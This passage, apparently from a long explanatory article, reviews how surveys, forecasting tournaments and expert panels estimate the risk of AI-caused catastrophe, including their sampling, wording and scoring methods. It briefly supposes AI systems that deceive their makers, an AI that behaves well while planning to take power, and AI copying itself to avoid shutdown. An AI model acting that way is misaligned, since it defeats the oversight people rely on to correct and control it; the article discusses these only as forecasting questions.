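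Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the objection that researchers worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for respondents overall, and people who had barely considered the subject probably didn't spend 15 minutes on the survey out of fear.

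This is a convincing defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to reply, and 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of such machines. If this tenth had given an average answer of 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have contributed about 5 of the 16.2 points in the mean without changing the median. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. Thinking about AI risk might make people worried, or worried people might think about it more.

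Other differences in who replied were small or would have biased the results in the opposite direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was higher than average. If they had replied at the average rate, respondents as a group might have been slightly more worried.

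Even a representative sample of AI researchers would not consist of people who know how likely a catastrophe is. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical factors. Publishing a paper on image recognition, for example, doesn't teach anyone how governments would react to a dangerous AI system. The answers also date from 2023, and researchers were still using them as their benchmark in November 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked an online forum for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of that survey should be out soon.

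### Asking for the biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London think that asking for a probability is the wrong approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its questions exclude other ways of seeing the risk. They instead asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

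The UCL paper appeared in March 2026, but the team collected its answers in June and July 2024, so it doesn't show that researchers have become calmer since 2023. Its sample is larger than that of AI Impacts, but its response rate is a weakness. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and offered no payment. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the survey. About 5.3% finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

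The 3.4% is easy to misread as the share of researchers who believe in existential risk. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is certain to flood elections with false information. They would answer 5%, the AI Impacts median, if asked for a probability of extinction, but may well say misinformation if asked for their main worry. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other, and the AI Impacts data contain direct evidence of this. The same researchers whose median for an existential catastrophe was 5% also rated eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals did not make the top five.

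The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading thousands of answers and coding them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Alignment and control accounts for 4.0% of the answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Combined with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, since some answers may appear in more than one category. That is about the same as malicious use, the most common worry. A fair comparison would also merge malicious use with misuse, which would restore the original order. But much of the gap between first place and sixteenth, where existential risk ranks in the UCL list, comes from how finely the team divided the subject.

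The malicious-use category may also include some fears of catastrophe. Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic could have written "bad actors" and been counted in this category.

The UCL survey shows that extinction is the main concern of few AI researchers, though news coverage can give the impression that the whole field thinks about little else. The share who named existential risk or alignment was similar in universities and companies, but it was 5% among those who think human-level AI is inevitable and 1% among those who don't. The survey does not measure the size of the risk, which could be large even if it isn't most researchers' main concern.

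### Safety leaders and support for a slowdown

The choice of respondents affects the results most when those respondents work on preventing the catastrophe. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of the field. In February 2026, before that year's summit, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers between 5% and 95%.

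The most optimistic of these leaders gave the same number as the median AI researcher of 2023. Selection alone would produce roughly this pattern, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. The more worried half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least 27% on average, so surveying only that half would have given a result not far from the leaders' 34%. One critic of the leaders' survey also said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had then given them essays by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading any of the essays.

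The leaders of AI safety organisations may still be right. They may worry more than other AI researchers because they know more about the risk, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show what the leaders believe, and so how they are likely to spend their organisations' money.

Unlike the AI Impacts question, the leaders' question did not mention AI as the cause. One respondent expected most of the risk to come from events such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad one. The leaders' 25% therefore covers all causes and includes futures that some of them would accept.

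Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. Many researchers may have changed their minds, but the 2023 question did not offer a complete stop, and it asked what would make researchers optimistic rather than what they wanted governments or companies to do. The reliability of the new figure also depends on how the pollster chose the researchers and how many of them replied.

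Support for a slowdown can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want a slowdown because they consider 2% too high, or because they are worried about unemployment. Another who puts it at 30% may oppose a slowdown because they think a rival country would get ahead. The same group of researchers could consistently give a median estimate of 5%, name misinformation as its main worry and vote to slow down.

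### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

All these surveys depend on people having a probability in mind, or at least being able to form one when asked. An experiment with the public, which Karger and colleagues ran alongside a forecasting tournament, casts doubt on that. Grace and colleagues cite it as an extreme example of the effect of wording. College graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk that AI would cause human extinction. When the questioners changed the answer format and gave the odds of some rare events as examples, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million.

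Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. People who are unsure of a quantity stay close to numbers they have just seen, so a list of very unlikely events may lead them to give a similarly low probability. Asking for a percentage can also raise answers, because people tend to use whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. Since the format and the examples changed together, it is impossible to tell from the two medians how much each contributed.

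Both versions of the question bias the answer, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as the public's real opinion. Most of these people probably had no stable number in mind and took one from the question.

It is uncertain whether wording influences AI researchers as easily. Grace and colleagues think that researchers' training and knowledge of the subject may protect them, but on other questions the wording clearly affected their answers. Some respondents were asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of this happening by several fixed dates, and their combined estimate reached 50% at 34 years away. The researchers also expected machines to be able to do every *occupation* about 70 years later than every *task*, although an occupation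 is roughly a collection of tasks.

These effects are large, but far smaller than a factor of 750,000. They also concern dates, and a forecaster can be bad at choosing a date and still know very well that 5% is not one in a million. The three direct questions about extinction varied the cause and the time limit but did not supply any example odds, so their agreement at 5% to 10% is not evidence about anchoring. The obvious test would be to give the version with the rare events to a random half of a few hundred AI researchers. Much of the doubt about the AI Impacts figure would disappear if that group's median stayed near 5%, but there would be little reason to trust the figure if the median fell to one in a million.

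### Before and after an event at Harvard

Arguments can also change the answers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

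The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did raised it. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after the event and none gave a lower one.

Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts, yet the audience's initial estimate was ten times the researchers' median. The obvious reason is that people who attend a talk by the author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a representative sample. Two changes to the question probably added to the difference. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which makes the answer a conditional probability. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.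 The middle range was 40–60%, which an undecided person might naturally choose. There was only one range below 5%, so someone who thought the probability was 1 in 15 million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%, and Kestin and Soares counted both as 2.5%.

The before-and-after comparison avoids most of these problems because the same people answered the same question twice. But there was no control group that spent the hour on something else, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. We also don't know whether the change lasted until the next day.

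The study provides almost no evidence about experts, because only ten people described their knowledge of the arguments as expert level. Eight of them did not change their answers and two lowered theirs, which could easily be chance. The result for newcomers is more relevant to the larger surveys. Only one in ten of the AI researchers who answered in 2023 had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and many had hardly thought about them. The 15 newcomers' answers changed by an average of 12 percentage points after an hour of discussion. Some of the researchers' answers may be just as easy to change, and a talk by a good sceptic might well lower them.

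### The same question put to language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, sent the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models, systems like ChatGPT that generate text. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reported a median estimate of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human answers.

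Such close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had studied the problem separately, because the models learned from largely overlapping collections of text, which probably include the AI Impacts survey and thousands of articles about it. Kauk found references to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations that came with the estimates. A figure of 10%, between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, is about what one would expect from a system that blends what people have published. Adding the models to the human respondents as further expert opinions would count many of the same opinions twice.

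The surrounding text may also have influenced the estimates. Kauk copied the question word for word, but the same message asked the model to choose the most likely cause of the disaster and described four candidates, including AI systems that deceive their makers and terrorists who use AI to create deadly germs. The question given to researchers in 2023 had no such list. If descriptions of possible causes make a catastrophe seem more likely, they could explain some of the difference between 5% and 10%. Kauk used only one prompt, in English, so the study doesn't show how much different wording would have changed the models' estimates.

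Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published opinion. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. And when models had more time to reason, their best estimate hardly changed but the upper end of their range went up. Kauk considers whether the more capable models have some information about their own abilities, but says the data do not establish this. More capable models might have memorized the published estimates better, or their makers might have trained them differently. To help decide between these explanations, Kauk proposes training a model on text with all the published estimates removed and checking whether it still answers 10%.

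## Forecasting tournaments and repeated expert panels

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on a question and lose nothing if they answer carelessly, whereas participants in a forecasting tournament may have to work for months and defend their numbers, and may be paid for doing well. The largest tournament about threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock leads with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised it.

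About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions such as who will win a foreign election. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, including about 30 AI specialists. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction included a fall in the population below 5,000. Participants also answered some of 45 questions about nearer events, so that the organisers could later check who had been right.

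### Four rounds of argument

Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third round, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last round, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

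These arguments changed few minds. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that the AI experts' median forecast of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, because the news during those months may have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

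The format may have been part of the problem. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback usually took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten the details. Another participant wanted to set up calls to understand the disagreements. Other comments quote dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

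The people who signed up were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts declined because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody knows how large any of these effects are, so the medians can't be corrected for them.

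### Paying people to predict each other

Because no organiser can wait until 2100 to pay whoever was right, the tournament used reciprocal scoring for the questions with dates after 2030. This method pays people for predicting what another skilled group will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organiser divides good forecasters into two teams, each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions earn the most.

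Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same number, the other two can win only by doing the modelling too.

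In the 2022 tournament, skilled people worked on the same question for four months, and their final estimates still differed by a factor of eight. A forecaster therefore couldn't assume that careful work on AI extinction leads everyone to the same answer.

A little algebra shows what the payment rewards. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others' average, with weight π, which grows with the prize. If *T* is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth and *M* is what the forecaster expects the others to say, the best number to report is

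(α*T* + π*M*) / (α + π).

If nobody has reason to think the others are biased, *M* equals *T* and forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 20%, expects everyone else to say 2%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth will report 6.5%. If the whole group makes the same mistake without noticing, the payment doesn't correct it. When the event can't be scored, reciprocal scoring rewards effort and a good understanding of other forecasters, and it rewards accuracy only if those forecasters are accurate.

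The 2022 tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only the predictions determined the reciprocal score, so participants could not improve it by shading their own forecasts. Someone who believed the risk was 30% could say so and still win. However, the score also gave participants no direct reason to make their own forecasts accurate.

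Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They told one group that a $100 prize would depend on how close their forecasts came to the real outcomes, a second group that it would depend on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups were equally accurate on their central estimates, and both were more accurate than the third. When the researchers scored each person's whole range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. This is a small reason for caution about using reciprocal scoring for AI risk, where the question is about an unlikely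 extreme.

People with high reciprocal scores in the tournament tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of AI experts who scored best, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But that top fifth was only five people, so its median was one person's answer. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known well. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

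### What three horizons reveal

The table gives the final medians for AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 let us estimate when they thought the risk of catastrophe would be highest, which a forecast for a single date would not. They gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, about eight years after the tournament, which is an annual hazard of about 0.04%. Dividing the chance of getting through to 2050 (95%) by the chance of getting through to 2030 (99.65%) gives a 95.3% chance of getting from 2030 to 2050, or a hazard of about 0.24% a year. The same calculation for 2050 to 2100 gives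 about 0.15% a year.

If the organisers had asked only about 2100, a reader spreading the 12% evenly would have got 0.16% a year and inferred a 1.3% risk by 2030, nearly four times the experts' actual estimate. The experts expected the annual risk to be low until 2030, highest between 2030 and 2050, and somewhat lower from then until 2100. The decline after 2050 could mean that they expected people to learn to control AI, or that they thought a world that reached 2050 intact was probably one of the safe ones.

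These hazards need not match any one forecaster's view, because the median forecasts for 2030 and 2050 can come from different people. An average over fifty years can also hide a decade of higher risk. Still, the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe follow the same pattern, with a hazard of about 0.001% a year until 2030, 0.04% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.03% after that.

The two groups also disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' figure for catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to eight. Part of this may be because few people can intuitively grasp the difference between 0.02% and 0.0001%, and the wording experiment described earlier showed how easily such answers change.

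For the period to 2100, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, and the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A government using these forecasts would have drawn different lessons depending on whether it wanted to prevent a billion deaths or extinction.

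The groups agreed more closely when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks. Both assigned the largest share to AI, so the eightfold difference between their probability estimates had little effect on their top funding priority.

### The record on AI progress

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The most striking result was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

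Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across all four questions, the average probability was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

The experts were therefore less wrong. The four results weren't independent, because most of the surprises came from language models improving faster than expected. It is safer to treat them as closer to a single result, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the results had been independent, multiplying the ratios would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'.

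Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts on climate technology expected too much progress in their own field. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, in which case the AI experts' better record would be partly luck.

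Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

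### Whether underrating progress means underrating risk

The participants' answers allow a rough test of whether people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated AI risk. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by AI before 2100. When they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. Among the AI experts who answered, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

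These two medians suggest an upper limit on how likely the superforecasters thought AGI was. The overall risk can't be smaller than the risk with AGI multiplied by the chance of AGI, so someone who gave both medians could put the probability of AGI by 2070 at no more than 0.225 / 1, or 22.5%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people. But forecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance could easily have underestimated the chance of AGI as well.

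Suppose the superforecasters underrated AI progress, and AGI by 2070 is certain. By their own reasoning, they should then raise their risk estimate from 0.225% to 1%. That would still be half the experts' original figure and a sixth of what the experts gave on the same assumption. Underrating progress can therefore explain a factor of about four, and the rest of the disagreement must come from beliefs about what happens once powerful AI exists.

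The institute also checked whether the people who forecast the near future best were more worried about the distant future, and every correlation was close to zero. So nobody can use the tournament's record so far to pick out the people whose estimates for 2100 deserve the most trust. The result doesn't show that progress is irrelevant to risk, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and on AI nearly everybody erred in the same direction, which leaves little difference between individuals to correlate with their level of worry.

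More forecasts will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 will be almost useless as a test. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no catastrophe and experts gave 99.65%, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

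### Asking again, under slow and rapid progress

Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so even a single expert's answer is better read as the middle of a wide range.

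A standing panel has the advantage that it can ask its members the same question again. When a one-off survey gets a higher number than the last one, respondents may have changed their minds, or the pollster may have reached different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel's eighth round repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

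The ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of catastrophe were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

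Converting these medians into annual hazards makes them easier to compare with the tournament's.

| Forecasters | Now to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

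If AI progress is rapid, the panel's experts think the yearly risk over the next few years would be about as high as in the two decades after 2030. The institute puts the difference between the scenarios at roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The panel's experts gave 10% by 2100 even when they assumed rapid progress, while the tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional estimate of 12%. The two groups were made up of different people, and the tournament drew heavily on effective altruists, so the lower figure is not evidence that AI experts have become less worried since 2022.

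The fivefold difference also doesn't measure how much a slowdown would help. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is sure that compulsory face masks save lives but still predicts more deaths in a country that requires them, because governments impose such rules when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also be one in which rival countries are racing and regulation is weak. If so, slowing AI down while leaving the rivalry in place might reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five. To measure the effect of a slowdown, the panel would have to ask forecasters to imagine one starting immediately with everything else unchanged.

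The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, their median estimate was 15% by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

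### The chance of a smaller disaster

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this event, so they aren't sceptical about every kind of harm from AI.

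Both groups gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' probability that it ever happens gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

The definition's threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than its threshold of $100 billion in losses. Even at $10 million per life, 50 deaths amount to $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion. A single crash of an AI-controlled airliner would meet the definition, so the 62% figure is weak evidence about whether people expect $100 billion losses.

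Small details of a definition can also decide whether an event counts. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

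### A ladder of losses

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that uses AI forecasters, extends this idea to a series of disasters. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of the most severe of these, the death of 10% of humanity, at 8.5% by 2050 from all causes, compared with less than 5% for AI alone. Like the language models that answered the AI Impacts question, these forecasters aren't independent of published human opinion, so their agreement with the panel's experts isn't separate confirmation.

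Suppose AI accidents on the bottom rung, which kill at least a thousand people, start to happen once a decade. The top rung is about 800,000 times as deadly. If events ten times as deadly happen a tenth as often, as in Steinhardt's list of past disasters, the top rung has a probability of about 1 in 8 million a year. If they happen about a third as often, the probability is about 1 in 9,000 a year. We could learn which is right by counting disasters on two or three rungs instead of just one, since that would show how quickly they become rarer as they get worse.

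The panel's experts evidently don't expect the pattern of past disasters to hold. A 62% chance of the small event by 2050 corresponds to an average of about one such event, and a 5% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 0.05. So in their view, if progress is rapid, an event 16 million times as deadly is only about 19 times as rare, rather than 16 million times as rare as on Steinhardt's curve. The experts must think that most of the danger of catastrophe comes from something other than much larger versions of small accidents.

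The number of smaller AI accidents could mislead forecasters in both directions about the risk of catastrophe. An AI system that planned to take power would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a decade without accidents would be weak evidence against a takeover. A series of accidents might even make a catastrophe less likely, since some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

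When losses are counted in money, it is also hard to decide which ones AI caused. A commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from two prediction websites, asks about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose popular model had an impact of around $1 trillion on the technology sector. Nobody died and nothing broke, but this would count as one of the worst AI disasters in history under a careless definition.

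Cybercrime losses will provide one of the earliest checks on the panel's forecasts. The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expect $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses will show within a few years how well the panel understands ordinary harm from AI. It can't show whether the panel's 10% estimate for 2100 is too high or too low, because a forecaster who is right about fraud can still be wrong about whether humans will stay in control.

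## Why well-informed forecasters still disagree

After the 2022 tournament, nobody could tell whether superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about extinction for deep reasons or because they had hardly talked to each other. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI each spent 25 to 100 hours on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

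The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running, which most definitions include.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Since the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the initial gap does not show how divided experts are in general. The important finding is that the gap shrank so little.

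| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The gap in percentage points fell by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six cited news about how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had told them. Only one cited something resembling a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

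### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. The first, which critics of the tournament had favoured, was that participants had not engaged enough or had not understood the other side's case. The project's design makes this explanation hard to defend. Sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

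At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. When asked to state the sceptics' case, the concerned group gave much the same list, and the sceptics stated the concerned group's case about as well.

Someone can recite an argument without understanding why others believe it, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. Even so, if ignorance of the arguments had caused most of the 250-fold gap, weeks of paid discussion should have narrowed it noticeably. Better engagement accounts for at most the five-percentage-point drop in the concerned group's median, and probably for much less.

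### What could change their minds by 2030

The groups may instead have disagreed about what would happen in the next few years, in which case their estimates would soon converge as events unfolded. To test this, participants and organisers listed about 250 possible cruxes, events that would change someone's estimate if they occurred, and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline.

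They needed a way to score the questions. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, the estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 15.7%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%. It has to be, because anyone who expects to be more worried after hearing the answer should be more worried already. A useful score must therefore measure how far the estimate moves in either direction. If *p* is the estimate before the answer and *q* the estimate after it, the distance moved is

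*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The question's value of information is the distance to expect on average:

P(yes) × *D*(*q* if yes, *p*) + P(no) × *D*(*q* if no, *p*).

The shutdown question scores 0.0045 with base-10 logarithms. The best possible question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, would score 0.217 for this forecaster. The shutdown question therefore gets about 2% of the maximum. An event that would greatly change someone's opinion scores close to zero if that person is sure it won't happen.

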